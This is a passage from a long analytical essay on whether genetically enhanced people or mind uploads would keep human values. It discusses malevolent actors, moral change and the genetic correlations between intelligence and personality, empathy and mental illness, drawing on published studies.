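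The warning applies equally to uploads. An accurate upload keeps the original person's vanity along with her kindness. Because the upload can run fast and be copied many times, she could become more powerful than any enhanced person.

How much an upload's past conduct should reassure us depends on why powerful people so often behave badly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, a 2020 study of cruel leaders and how to keep them from power, allows for two explanations. Power may make people worse, or ruthless people may be more likely to win it, because anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a disadvantage in a lawless struggle. If the ruthless win more often, an organisation could upload someone who has behaved decently for sixty years, give her authority without a struggle and expect her to stay decent. But if power itself makes people worse, her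 record is much less reassuring, because she never had that kind of power.

### From a genome to a character

Millidge thinks that making enhanced people kinder as well as cleverer would require a very detailed understanding of how genetic differences become differences in character. He considers this at least as hard as predicting what an AI will learn from its training data, and much harder to study. AI researchers can train a model, look at the result, change something and train it again. Geneticists mostly have to rely on correlations among existing people, which are least informative about the very unusual people he has in mind. Creating babies to see how they turn out would raise serious ethical problems, and each trial would take about 20 years.

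Parents and teachers can only partly control a child's values through upbringing. A school can choose what a girl reads in class, but she'll find other books, and if she thinks her teachers are feeding her propaganda, she may well conclude the opposite of what they intended. Parents and teachers also have to start again with each child. An AI company that gets one model right can copy it, but even clones raised in similar homes would differ because of chance events in their development.

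Millidge's argument here is strongest against people who want to improve on ordinary character. Parents have always raised children without knowing how a genome produces a conscience, and most have turned out fairly decent children. If an enhanced child develops much as other children do, nobody needs to understand the process for it to work. Ignorance becomes dangerous when parents or clinics change so much that they can no longer count on ordinary development, and nobody knows how much change that takes.

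Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a less ambitious option than making every child good, which is to reject only the embryos with the highest polygenic scores for traits such as psychopathy and sadism, for example those above the 99th percentile. This would hardly change the average person, but it would work well only if the scores were accurate. If the correlation between score and trait were 0.2, to take an illustrative figure, rejecting the top 1% of scores would prevent only about 3% of the cases in which someone ended up in the top 1% for the trait.

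Most of these difficulties don't apply to an upload, whose character is already formed, although engineers still have to find out which details of the brain matter. Experiments can also be quick, since an upload running at 100 times human speed would live 20 years in about ten weeks. Once her operators are satisfied with her, they can copy her instead of starting again with somebody new.

Millidge lists the ability to pause, copy and restore a mind among the advantages of AI, and says that doing the same with human brains would be essentially equivalent to uploading. By that reasoning, uploads should be easier to align than enhanced people. But he compares enhanced people with AI, so he doesn't rank the two human routes. Uploads also lack another advantage he attributes to AI, that engineers know roughly how it works. An emulated brain could be nearly as mysterious as the original, even if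 researchers could record everything that happened in it.

### Whether everyone else could cope

Millidge claims that enhancement's only advantage for alignment is that it would come later and leave more time to prepare. kh calls this clearly false in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. Besides arguing that similar people have similar values, kh lists many advantages that come from the society enhanced people would live in. They would grow up in different families, schools and countries, so no single company would control them. They would need much the same environment as everyone else, so they would have little reason to make it unlivable. They would also live under the same laws as everyone else. kh's example is that a law making it harder to manipulate a young genius's parents out of their property would also protect the Amish.

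These are good answers to the point about selfishness, because they give reasons to expect tolerable behaviour even from people with ordinary values. They also help compare the two human routes, though kh doesn't use them that way. An upload needs electricity but not breathable air. One company might own thousands of uploads, and copying one would cost much less than raising a child.

The reader who trusted other enhanced people to deal with a 1% minority of psychopaths added that the psychopaths would have reasons to cooperate. The reader didn't expect the share to reach 10% unless many participants in the genetic studies had cheated on tests or misreported their results. In that case, a score meant to predict intelligence would partly predict dishonesty.

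Psychopaths may already make up more than 1% of people in existing societies. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples of adults from Western countries and estimated that about 4.5% were psychopaths. The estimate depends heavily on the definition, and was 1.2% when researchers used a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. In samples from certain professions, including managers and executives, the estimate was 12.9%.

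The danger from a small minority depends a great deal on how people divide power. Suppose 12.9% of the candidates for high office are psychopaths. A council of ten candidates chosen at random has about a 75% chance of including at least one psychopath, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of having a psychopathic majority. If one candidate rules alone, the chance of a psychopath in charge is about 1 in 8. The reader's reply is therefore fairly convincing for parliaments and courts, but much less so for things one person could do in secret, such as releasing an engineered virus.

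A decent majority must also recognise the people it needs to restrain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, most studies of psychopaths use prisoners, so they miss those clever enough not to get caught. Smart people can also lie on the questionnaires. Truman believed Stalin would stand by his agreements, and a highly intelligent enhanced person might be even harder to see through. Recognising dangerous people wouldn't be enough either. Millidge asks what a society should do if a tenth of a batch of enhanced people turn out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Killing them, locking them up for life and brainwashing them are all terrible options.

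Ordinary people may not even want to restrain the ruthless. David Althaus, who co-wrote the study of cruel leaders, finds the same features in Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism. Their followers were certain they were right, divided humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and were willing to use any means. Even according to that study, such ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. If most enhanced people shared a creed like that, a low rate of psychopathy among them would offer little protection.

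With uploads, there might be no majority to restrain the ruthless. If ten million enhanced people each have a 1% chance of being ruthless, about 100,000 of them will be, and the other 9.9 million can oppose them. If there are instead ten million copies of one person, who had a 1% chance of being ruthless without anyone noticing, the expected number of ruthless copies is still 100,000, but the actual number will be either zero or ten million. Uploading many different people would avoid this, but each of them would have to be checked.

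The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it crucial to screen the first people to be uploaded. Volunteers may need especially careful screening. Laakasuo and colleagues (2020) found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to use others for one's own ends, approved more of mind uploading. The study measured approval, not willingness to be scanned, so it is only a hint about who would volunteer.

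### More capable but not wiser

One objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that enhanced people might be more capable without being wiser. Benson-Tilsen illustrates it with a three-year-old who has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The argument is that competent people who lack wisdom could already destroy humanity with technology, so raising competence alone would add to the danger.

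One reader of the list pointed out a practical reason to expect this imbalance. Nobody has a test for wisdom comparable to an IQ test, and developing one and collecting enough results for geneticists to use would take far too long. The reader considered this the strongest argument against enhancement, but also thought wisdom might be easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen has some hope for that too, and suggests that better ideas in the surrounding culture could make people wiser if they also had some extra intelligence.

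It isn't clear how closely wisdom and intelligence go together. Another reader noted that there must be millions of people with IQs above 145 and that almost none of them are doing anything about the danger from AI, and inferred that intelligence contributes surprisingly little to good strategic judgement. But many of those people may disagree about the danger, and others have jobs and families. In the discussion of kh's note, somebody suggested that cleverer people might seek more power and be better at defending false beliefs. Someone replied that there seemed to be no scientific case for the claim about power, and that cleverer people probably seek slightly less of it. The person who made the suggestion had a paper in mind about false beliefs, but later withdrew it as evidence because its result hadn't replicated.

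Benson-Tilsen also gives a more specific reason for concern, which is that enhancement might greatly speed up invention without speeding up moral change. Some kinds of research are held up by the lack of a very difficult idea, which cleverer people should find sooner. Changes in values depend more on persuasion, on time to work through conflicts between principles and habits, and on decisions about what to care about. People could therefore keep their values perfectly and still gain powers that those values give them little guidance on using.

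The analogy is unfair to enhanced children in one way, because the three-year-old gets her strength overnight. An enhanced girl would grow into her abilities over about twenty years, surrounded by adults who could tell her no. Those years, which make Millidge's experiments so slow, would also give her time to develop some judgement.

For an upload, the objection depends on how she becomes more capable. If engineers only run her 100 times faster, she has more time to think about each decision as well as more power to act. But she can't speed up other people's advice, so a friend who takes a day to answer will seem to her to take more than three months. If the engineers instead suddenly give her much greater insight, she is more like the three-year-old.

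### Whether moral change is drift or progress

Millidge's remaining premise is that the moral principles people most want to preserve are mainly cultural. Children learn them through language, and societies teach them partly because people who follow them cooperate better. If so, a human body is neither necessary nor sufficient for having them. A language model can learn them from text, and an enhanced child could grow up without them if the people around her stopped believing in them.

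History gives this premise some support. In 1800, slavery was legal in much of the world, and many respectable people defended it. Today it's illegal almost everywhere, and most people find it abhorrent. Human genes can't have changed enough in two centuries to explain the difference.

If culture matters this much, Millidge's worry about mapping a genome to a character loses some force, since even a child with an unusual genome would learn her principles from other people. Both premises can still be partly true. Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that genes account for about 30 to 50% of the variation in adult personality. That estimate compares people who live in the same period, so it doesn't measure how much they all differ from people born two centuries earlier. Genes might help explain why one woman is more compassionate than her neighbour, while culture explains why both oppose slavery.

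The abolition of slavery is also a change in principles, which are only part of what people care about. In 1800, parents loved their children, and people resented insults and grieved for their friends, as they do now. History can be quite encouraging to someone who wants to preserve that broader set of motives, but it's more troubling for Millidge, who cares most about the principles.

If changes like these are drift, ordinary reproduction has failed to preserve human values for centuries. Millidge would be right that enhanced people wouldn't keep today's values by default, but other people's descendants wouldn't either, so this part of his argument would give no special reason to avoid enhancement. People who want to keep today's principles would have a reason to prefer uploads of living adults, at least if those uploads changed less than each new generation does. If uploading had existed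 in 1800, slaveholders could also have used it to preserve their principles.

If the changes in values are progress, they don't count against enhancement. Earlier generations would have been wrong to disapprove of many modern values, and enhanced people might correct mistakes that people are making now. Millidge doubts that anyone can establish that the changes are progress, because nobody can see how history would have gone otherwise and there is no neutral measure of moral improvement. He also objects that if whatever future humans come to value is right by definition, people could say the same about future AIs.

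kh doesn't define progress that way. In kh's note, a change counts in its favour if people reach it by thinking carefully, understanding more and becoming better versions of themselves. kh's example is a future devoted to making tiny molecular squiggles. If some process merely replaced humanity with a machine that made them, that wouldn't show that squiggles were what people had truly valued all along. If people reflected carefully and decided to make squiggles, it might. This avoids Millidge's objection, because it doesn't approve of every outcome, but it doesn't favour biology as such. An accurate upload who can still learn and reconsider could meet the same standard.

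Real moral change is probably a mixture. Some people turned against slavery because they read the accounts of those who had escaped it, which looks like the kind of reflection kh has in mind. But in the twentieth century, millions of people with ordinary genes adopted the ideologies Althaus describes, some within a few years. Enhanced people and uploads who kept the human way of revising their values could change in either way. Which way they changed would depend partly on whether they still had to listen to the people they were harming.

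## How selecting for intelligence can change other traits

If many of the variants that raise intelligence also push temperament in one direction, an enhanced child could be less like other people than her parents expect. The size of this difference depends on the genetic correlation between intelligence and the temperament trait, such as sociability. A person's genetic total for a trait is the sum of the true effects of their variants on that trait. The genetic correlation is the correlation between people's totals for the two traits across a population. It ranges from −1 to +1, and at 0 one total doesn't help predict the other.

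The genetic correlation between two traits can differ a good deal from their observed correlation. Suppose clever people are friendlier than average, but only because good schools make children both clever and friendly. Parents chosen for intelligence would then be friendly too, but their children wouldn't inherit the friendliness. *Selection on Multiple Traits* (Walsh, 2023) gives a similar example, in which parents bred for one trait are also above average in another. The second trait may rise, fall or stay the same in their offspring, depending on the genetic correlation. So the character of clever people today is weak evidence about the character of people selected for intelligence.

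### Where genetic correlations come from

The simplest way that selecting for intelligence can change another trait is through pleiotropy, in which one variant affects both. For example, a variant might alter a receptor that neurons use for both memory and fear. *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* gives a reason to expect pleiotropy to be common. The genome has a limited number of genes, so the same genes and pathways serve many functions. An embryo with a pleiotropic variant gets both effects, whether her parents selected her or someone edited the variant into her genome.

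A variant can also affect a second trait through the first. *HOPS* gives the example of LDL cholesterol. Any variant that raises it should also raise the risk of heart disease, because the cholesterol itself does the damage. Intelligence might work like this if schools moved clever girls up a year and being the youngest in the class made them shy. Choosing different variants wouldn't help, since every variant that made a girl cleverer would also make her shyer, but the effect would disappear if schools stopped moving girls up. The second trait can also affect the first. If persistent children do better on IQ tests, selecting for high scores will produce children who are more persistent, while editing variants that affect only memory will not.

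Two variants can also be inherited together because they are close to each other on a chromosome. Parents pass on their chromosomes in long blocks, so a variant that raises intelligence may usually come with a nearby one that raises anxiety. Geneticists can test whether a single variant causes both effects, but *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* reports that some of the places in the genome that contribute to correlated traits show no obvious sign of such a variant. An embryo selected for the intelligence variant inherits the whole block, including the anxiety variant. An editor could change the intelligence variant alone, but only if she knew which of the two it was. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, point out that researchers know very few of the causal variants for common diseases with certainty. Changing the wrong variant may bring no gain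 in the intended trait and have an unknown effect on another.

People's choice of partners can link traits even when no variant affects both. In the families analysed in *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ*, women with higher IQs tended to have taller husbands (a correlation of 0.18), and men with higher IQs tended to have taller wives (0.11). Their children inherit variants for both traits, so over the generations these variants increasingly occur together in the same people. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* describes a test for non-random pairing. If people chose partners at random, the number of risk variants on someone's odd-numbered chromosomes wouldn't predict the number on their even-numbered ones.

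This kind of correlation mostly disappears among the embryos of one couple, because parents pass on each chromosome independently. An embryo that inherits the version of chromosome 3 that favors higher intelligence is no more likely to inherit the version of chromosome 5 that favors greater height. Editing a variant on one chromosome doesn't change the other chromosomes either.

Geneticists can also mistake the effects of parents or places for the effects of a person's own genes. A mother's variants may make her more likely to read to her son, who inherits half of them and also benefits from the reading, so the variants seem to act in him when they act through her. Variants common in a prosperous region can be wrongly linked to both high test scores and low body weight, just as social advantages distorted some early polygenic scores. A couple's embryos would all have the same parents and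 grow up in the same place, so choosing one over another would change neither influence. *Disentangling the Causal Effects of Education and Participation Bias on Alzheimer Disease* adds that biased samples can create apparent genetic overlap. For example, if most of a study's volunteers are either clever or unusually helpful, the two traits will look opposed even if they are unrelated in the general population.

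Family comparisons can remove many of these distortions. In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary estimates with estimates based on which variants children happened to inherit from their parents. The genetic correlation between education and body mass index was −0.29 in the ordinary estimates and −0.07 in the family estimates. The differences were statistically significant for 22 pairs of traits, but the two methods gave similar results for many others. The family estimates are therefore a better basis for predicting the side effects of embryo selection.

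*Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (Veller and Coop, 2024) shows that even these estimates can include the effects of other variants on the same chromosome. This matters less for embryo selection than for gene editing, because the chosen embryo inherits long stretches of chromosome, whereas someone who edits a single variant won't get the effects of the others.

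### How far another trait moves

Geneticists call the change in one trait that follows from selecting on another a correlated response. With both changes measured in ordinary standard deviations, the formula that Walsh derives becomes:

change in Y = *r*<sub>g</sub> × (*h*<sub>Y</sub> / *h*<sub>X</sub>) × genetic gain in X

Here X is the trait under selection, Y is the other trait, *r*<sub>g</sub> is their genetic correlation and *h* is the square root of heritability. If a trait has a heritability of 0.5, *h* is about 0.71, so people whose genetic total is one SD above the mean will average about 0.71 SDs above the mean in the trait.

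In the formula, dividing the gain in X by *h*<sub>X</sub> converts it into genetic SDs. Multiplying by *r*<sub>g</sub> gives the expected difference in the genetic total for Y, because a person who is two SDs above average on one total will on average be 2 × *r*<sub>g</sub> SDs above average on the other. Multiplying by *h*<sub>Y</sub> converts the result back into ordinary SDs.

Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence has a heritability of 0.5, another trait, Y, has a heritability of 0.4, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.2. A gain of 15 IQ points is one ordinary SD, or 1.41 genetic SDs. Multiplying by the genetic correlation gives a change in Y of 0.28 genetic SDs. Multiplying that by 0.63, the square root of Y's heritability, converts it to about 0.18 ordinary SDs. A gain of 50 points would change Y by about 0.60 ordinary SDs.

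If Y is sociability and the correlation is −0.2, the average child with 15 extra points would be about as sociable as someone at the 43rd percentile today, a difference few parents would notice. With 50 extra points, the average child would be at about the 28th percentile, which teachers might notice in a whole class of such children. About 8% of these children would be more than two SDs below today's average sociability, compared with 2.3% of children today.

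The side effect is smaller if intelligence is more heritable, because the same gain in IQ requires a smaller genetic change. If heritability were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a gain of 15 points would change Y by about 0.15 SDs. The formula applies only to genetic gains. If a girl gained 15 points from better teaching, her genetic variants for sociability would stay the same.

### Disorders with a threshold

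A small average change can make a large difference to how many people have a rare disorder. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard model in which everyone has some liability to a disease, made up of genetic and environmental risks. Liability follows a bell curve, and people become ill if theirs is above a threshold. For a disorder that affects 1% of people, the threshold is 2.33 SDs above the average.

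Suppose liability to the disorder has a heritability of 0.8 and a genetic correlation of +0.2 with intelligence. By the same formula, a gain of 15 IQ points raises average liability by about 0.25 SDs. The threshold is then 2.07 SDs above the new average, and about 1.9% of people exceed it. A gain of 50 points raises average liability by 0.84 SDs, and about 7% exceed the threshold.

The table also includes the gain of about 7 points that Nucleus's figures imply. The table's figures depend on the spread of liability staying the same and on these correlations holding for large gains, which they may not.

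| Genetic gain in IQ | Change in Y (correlation +0.2) | People with the disorder (correlation +0.2) | People with the disorder (correlation −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% | 1% |
| 7 points | 0.08 SDs | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 15 points | 0.18 SDs | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 points | 0.60 SDs | 7% | 0.08% |

The sign of the correlation matters, but uncertainty about the sign also raises the expected risk. Selection can prevent the disorder in at most the one person in a hundred who would otherwise have had it, but it can cause the disorder in many more. If correlations of +0.2 and −0.2 were equally likely, the expected share of people with the disorder after a gain of 50 points would be about 3.5%.

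Choosing among a few embryos would usually have much smaller side effects. Lencz and colleagues simulated couples who chose the embryo with the lowest score for one disease, using a score that explained 10% of the variation in liability. With five embryos and a genetic correlation of −0.1 between that disease and another, the risk of the other rose by about 6%, for example from 1% to 1.06%. The most negative correlation they found in a database of diseases was −0.3, which could raise the risk of the other disease from 1% to 1.22%. These increases are small because choosing among five embryos with such a score lowers liability to the first disease by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

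### Selecting without moving the other trait

Parents can avoid a correlated response. If a clinic knows every embryo's genetic totals for intelligence and sociability, it can use the sociability total to predict the intelligence total, subtract the prediction from the actual total, and choose the embryo with the largest remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with sociability, so on average this selection raises intelligence without changing sociability.

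Holding a trait fixed reduces the gain in intelligence surprisingly little. If the trait's genetic correlation with intelligence is 0.2, the prediction accounts for 0.2², or 4%, of the genetic variance in intelligence. The remainder has the other 96%, so its SD is √0.96, or about 0.98, of the original. Selecting just as strongly on the remainder therefore gives 98% of the gain, about 49 IQ points instead of 50. The loss grows with the correlation, reaching 13% of the gain at 0.5, and with the number of traits held fixed. Holding ten traits fixed would lose about 23% of the gain if each had a correlation of 0.2 with intelligence and none with the others.

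An editor could achieve the same thing by using only variants that don't affect sociability, or by choosing variants whose effects on sociability cancel out. Even if the genetic correlation between intelligence and sociability is zero, editing for intelligence could still change sociability, because the zero could be the average of many variants that raise sociability and many that lower it. An editor who picked a few dozen variants only for their effects on intelligence could easily end up with more of one kind than the other.

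The trade-off is this small only if the clinic knows the genetics of sociability, which is a demanding requirement. If its sociability score captured only a quarter of the genetic variation in the trait, correcting for that score would remove about a quarter of the side effect, assuming the variants it missed have the same relationship to intelligence as the ones it found. The change in sociability after a gain of 50 points would then fall from 0.60 to 0.45 SDs. The clinic can't correct for a trait nobody has measured, and a subtle capacity such as being moved by a stranger's distress is much harder to measure than height.

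Holding a trait fixed also gets harder when selection is repeated, as it would be in proposals to select over several laboratory generations of egg- and sperm-like cells. Mortimer and James (1987), in *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection*, simulated ten generations of selection with a rule meant to hold one trait fixed. In general, the rule kept working only when a single location in the genome affected that trait. Otherwise, selection changed how common different variants were, which changed the genetic correlation and made the original rule wrong. They also describe an experiment in which a breeder selected mice for weight gain while trying to keep food intake the same. This worked for four generations, but then food intake began to change along with weight gain.

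The simulated variants had unusually large effects, so Mortimer and James expect the rule to hold for longer when a trait depends on many variants with small effects. They suggest re-estimating the correlation in each generation. Mouse breeders can do that by measuring each new litter, but a laboratory that produces each generation of cells directly from the last would have no new traits to measure until children from the final generation grew up.

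### When the score captures only part of the genetics

The formula assumes that selection acts on all genetic influences on intelligence, but parents can select only on a polygenic score, which captures some of them. If the score is like a random sample of the relevant variants, the side effects shrink roughly in proportion to the IQ gain. For example, if the predicted gain was 7 points and the actual gain was 3, the change in sociability would also be less than half of what was predicted.

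Real scores, unlike random samples, depend partly on what the original study measured. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* (Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2025) separated the genetics of solving new problems from the genetics of using acquired knowledge. The variants for problem-solving tended to lower the risk of schizophrenia, while those specific to knowledge tended to raise it. The UK Biobank test behind the Nucleus score draws on both abilities, so the effect of selecting on that score depends on how much of each it captures.

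Some geneticists use years of education as a stand-in for intelligence, because far more people have reported their schooling than have taken intelligence tests. Londono-Correa and colleagues estimate that about 44% of the genetic variation in education is unrelated to the abilities they measured. Selecting on a score built from education data would therefore also favor other traits that keep people in school, which might include ambition, patience or obedience.

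Scores also contain errors from the studies used to build them. Tan and colleagues estimate that about 48% of the variation in ordinary estimates of variants' effects on education is unrelated to the variants' direct effects on the people who carry them. For example, because intelligent people tend to marry tall people, an ordinary study may wrongly find that some height variants slightly raise intelligence. Parents who selected on the resulting score would get slightly taller children, with no gain in intelligence from those variants. If the same error involved variants that affect temperament, selection could change temperament much more per IQ point gained than the genetic correlation suggests.

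The sibling comparisons that test whether a score predicts intelligence can also show whether selecting on it would change other traits. Suppose that differences in the score between siblings correlate at 0.25 with differences in their IQs and at 0.05 with differences in their sociability. If siblings resemble each other about equally in both traits, selecting on the score would raise sociability by about a fifth of an SD for every 15 IQ points gained. Researchers would need about 3,100 pairs of siblings, all tested for both IQ and sociability, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.05.

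## What genetic studies find about personality, empathy and mental illness

To predict how selecting for intelligence would change a child's character, geneticists need to know the genetic correlation between intelligence and each relevant trait. They have fairly good estimates for personality and mental illness and weaker ones for empathy. They have done very little work on beliefs, which are closer to values than the other traits.

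To estimate these correlations, researchers usually take a GWAS of each trait, often from different people, and check whether variants that go with higher scores on one trait also tend to go with higher scores on the other. Because the same people don't have to be tested for both traits, researchers can compare almost any two, but biases in either study can distort the result. They report an estimate such as 0.19 ± 0.04, where 0.04 is the standard error. The true value is probably within about twice the standard error, or 0.08, of the estimate.

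### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Extraverted people are sociable, assertive and energetic. Agreeable people are compassionate, respectful and trusting, and conscientious people are organised and responsible. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, low mood and emotional volatility, and openness to experience covers imagination, curiosity and sensitivity to beauty. Agreeableness is the trait closest to concern for others.

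In September 2026 *Nature* published the largest genetic study of personality traits so far, according to QIMR Berghofer's *Genes linked to personality traits may influence our health* (2026). The preprint, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), combined data from 46 groups of participants, totaling from about 611,000 people for agreeableness to 1.14 million for neuroticism. It found 1,257 variants associated with at least one trait, but each has a tiny effect. One copy of a typical extraversion variant would move an average person from the 50th percentile for extraversion to the 50.35th.

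Common genetic variants together explained 9.3% of the differences between people in extraversion, 8.3% in neuroticism, 7.4% in openness, 7.1% in conscientiousness and 4.8% in agreeableness. Geneticists call this share the SNP heritability. Schwaba and colleagues then corrected for the imprecision of short personality questionnaires, which raised the shares to between 10.5% and 16.2%. Even the corrected figures are well below the 30 to 50% that the Center on Long-Term Risk gives for all genetic influences on adult personality, partly because studies of common variants miss rare ones.

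The polygenic scores built from this work are even weaker, explaining on average 3.6% of the variation in extraversion and 1% in agreeableness among people who weren't in the original study. They would therefore be of little help to a clinic that wanted to raise intelligence without changing agreeableness. If agreeableness is 40% heritable, the score captures about a fortieth of its genetic variation, so correcting for it would remove only about a fortieth of any side effect on agreeableness. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Michel Nivard, who co-supervised the study, sees little point in using genetics to predict an individual's personality.

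Agreeableness is also the trait whose genetics vary most from place to place. The genetic correlation between results from different groups of Western countries averaged 0.65 for agreeableness, compared with 0.90 for extraversion. Perhaps people in different countries mean different things when they call themselves kind or trusting. Whatever the reason, a side effect that researchers estimated in Britain might differ in the United States.

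The largest collection of evidence on the link between personality and intelligence comes from ordinary psychological testing. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) pooled studies that gave people both ability tests and personality questionnaires. The underlying *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database* covers research from 1925 to 2013. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error, and the number of people tested. General mental ability means overall performance on ability tests, and fluid ability means skill at solving unfamiliar problems.

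| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | Correlation with fluid ability |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.26 (280,446 people) | 0.09 (102,353 people) |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 (403,087) | −0.10 (120,548) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 (345,165) | −0.14 (81,840) |
| Extraversion | −0.02 (393,929) | 0.01 (111,405) |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 (329,621) | −0.04 (79,433) |
| Compassion (part of agreeableness) | 0.26 (357,568) | −0.07 (41,967) |
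| Lack of aggression | 0.00 (23,318) | 0.09 (889) |
| Machiavellianism | 0.01 (3,247) | 0.20 (1,070) |

Clever people are more open than average and slightly less neurotic, but about as agreeable as everyone else. The 0.26 correlation for compassion would be very encouraging if it were typical, but it comes from only 17 samples, and most of the 357,568 people were probably in Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), Stanek and Ones note that some of their results weaken without that survey. Compassion also has a slightly negative correlation with fluid ability, so we can't safely conclude that cleverer people are kinder.

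Small studies can give different answers. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, tested 299 Spanish university students and found a correlation of −0.24 between agreeableness and general ability. Chance would rarely produce a correlation that large in a sample of this size. But students are a selected group, and selection can make unrelated traits look negatively correlated.

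These are correlations between observed traits, which can differ from genetic correlations. Neuroticism's genetic correlation with general intelligence is about −0.16, which is similar to the observed one. With the heritabilities in the earlier example (0.5 for intelligence and 0.4 for the other trait), a genetic gain of 15 IQ points would lower average neuroticism by about 0.14 SDs, and a gain of 50 points would lower it by about 0.48 SDs. That would spare many people much misery, but some might also worry less about having hurt somebody.

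Openness has a stronger genetic link with knowledge. Londono-Correa and colleagues estimate a genetic correlation of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.55) between openness and the part of acquired knowledge that is unrelated to reasoning or speed. A couple who selected for vocabulary would probably have a more curious child. That child might also be more likely to question the couple's religion, which they could regard as value drift.

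The preprint's results for reasoning are less clear because some of the printed numbers can't be right. It gives openness a genetic correlation of 0.03 with reasoning, but a confidence interval of −0.17 to −0.01, which doesn't contain 0.03. For conscientiousness it gives −0.04, almost at the edge of an interval from −0.18 to −0.03. The text describes both correlations as weakly negative, and any value in either interval would be small. The personality data came from the Million Veteran Program and were analysed by Gupta and colleagues (2024) in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*. The participants were about 65 on average, only 8% were women, and they answered two questions about each trait.

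### Caring about people and reading their emotions

Empathy is closer to values than most personality traits are, but its genetics are less well studied. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro et al., 2018) used data from 46,861 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe who completed the Empathy Quotient. This questionnaire has 40 scored questions about how well people understand others' feelings and how they respond to them.

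Common variants accounted for 11% of the variation in empathy scores, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. No single variant passed the strict test geneticists use when examining millions of variants at once, so the study identified no reliable "empathy variant". Twin and family studies attribute more of the variation to genes, and Warrier and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 35%.

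The genetic correlation between empathy and extraversion was 0.45 ± 0.08, so the questionnaire may partly measure how much people enjoy company. The correlation with autism was −0.27 ± 0.07. Autistic people often have difficulty working out what someone else feels, but studies generally find that they respond normally once they know, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that variants for autism make people uncaring.

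Empathy also had positive genetic correlations with schizophrenia (0.19 ± 0.04) and anorexia (0.32 ± 0.09). Parents who selected against schizophrenia could therefore slightly lower their child's empathy. If choosing among five embryos reduced liability to schizophrenia by a quarter of an SD, average empathy would fall by about 0.03 SDs, too little to notice.

The result most relevant to enhancement is that Warrier and colleagues found no significant genetic correlation between self-reported empathy and years of schooling, which they used as a stand-in for intelligence. This is reassuring, but a study of this size could easily miss a small correlation. If the standard error was about 0.04, as it was for schizophrenia, a true correlation of −0.1 would fail their significance test more than half the time.

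Suppose intelligence did have a genetic correlation of −0.1 with empathy. With a heritability of 0.35 for empathy and 0.5 for intelligence, a gain of 15 IQ points would lower average empathy by 0.08 SDs, and a gain of 50 points by 0.28 SDs. The larger drop is less than half the 0.65 SD average gap between men and women on the questionnaire, but it would raise the share of people more than two SDs below today's average from 2.3% to about 4.3%. So the study gives parents who choose among ten embryos little reason to worry, but it can't rule out a socially important change after much larger gains.

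A separate GWAS by the same research group used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that describes what the person is feeling. The test measures performance, so participants can't score highly just by thinking well of themselves. Unlike questionnaire scores, scores on this test have a positive genetic correlation with education. Selecting for intelligence may therefore produce children who are better at recognising emotions.

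People can recognise an emotion without caring about it. A nurse and a confidence trickster both benefit from noticing that an old man is lonely. The genetic correlation between the Eyes Test and the questionnaire is only 0.18 ± 0.06, and people's scores on the two correlate at about 0.1. If selection improved the ability to read faces and left concern for others unchanged, most children would probably be more considerate because they would notice more, but a ruthless child would be better at manipulating people.

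Parents may also worry that a cleverer child would be more interested in machines than in people. *Social and non-social autism symptoms and trait domains are genetically dissociable* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2019) examined systemising, the drive to analyse and build systems, in 51,564 people. Systemising was genetically correlated with cognitive ability (0.19 ± 0.04) and autism (0.26 ± 0.06), but not significantly with the Empathy Quotient. In 2,221 autistic people, a polygenic score for systemising predicted repetitive behaviour but not social difficulties. Variants that increase a child's interest in systems may therefore leave her fondness for other people unchanged.

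Newer work has begun to rely less on adults' self-reports. Hegemann, Corfield and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic and phenotypic heterogeneity in early neurodevelopmental traits*, used mothers' reports on 58,630 Norwegian three-year-olds, of whom about 43,000 had usable genetic data. Prosocial behaviour, such as helping and sharing, formed a distinct group of traits in both the mothers' answers and the genetic analysis. The researchers also compared the children's traits with the genetics of autism, ADHD and schizophrenia. The same method could show whether variants for intelligence affect how readily small children help others, though mothers might also describe their children too favourably.

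### Mental illness and the choice of test

Schizophrenia has opposite genetic links with reasoning and knowledge, but this result depends on how researchers separate the two abilities. Londono-Correa and colleagues combined genetic results from tests of reaction time, reasoning and knowledge. The knowledge results were equivalent to a sample of about 438,000 people. They then removed from reasoning whatever it shared with reaction time, and from knowledge whatever it shared with reaction time or reasoning. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder both had negative genetic correlations with reaction-time performance and the remaining part of reasoning (−0.16 to −0.28), and positive correlations with the remaining part of knowledge (0.11 to 0.15).

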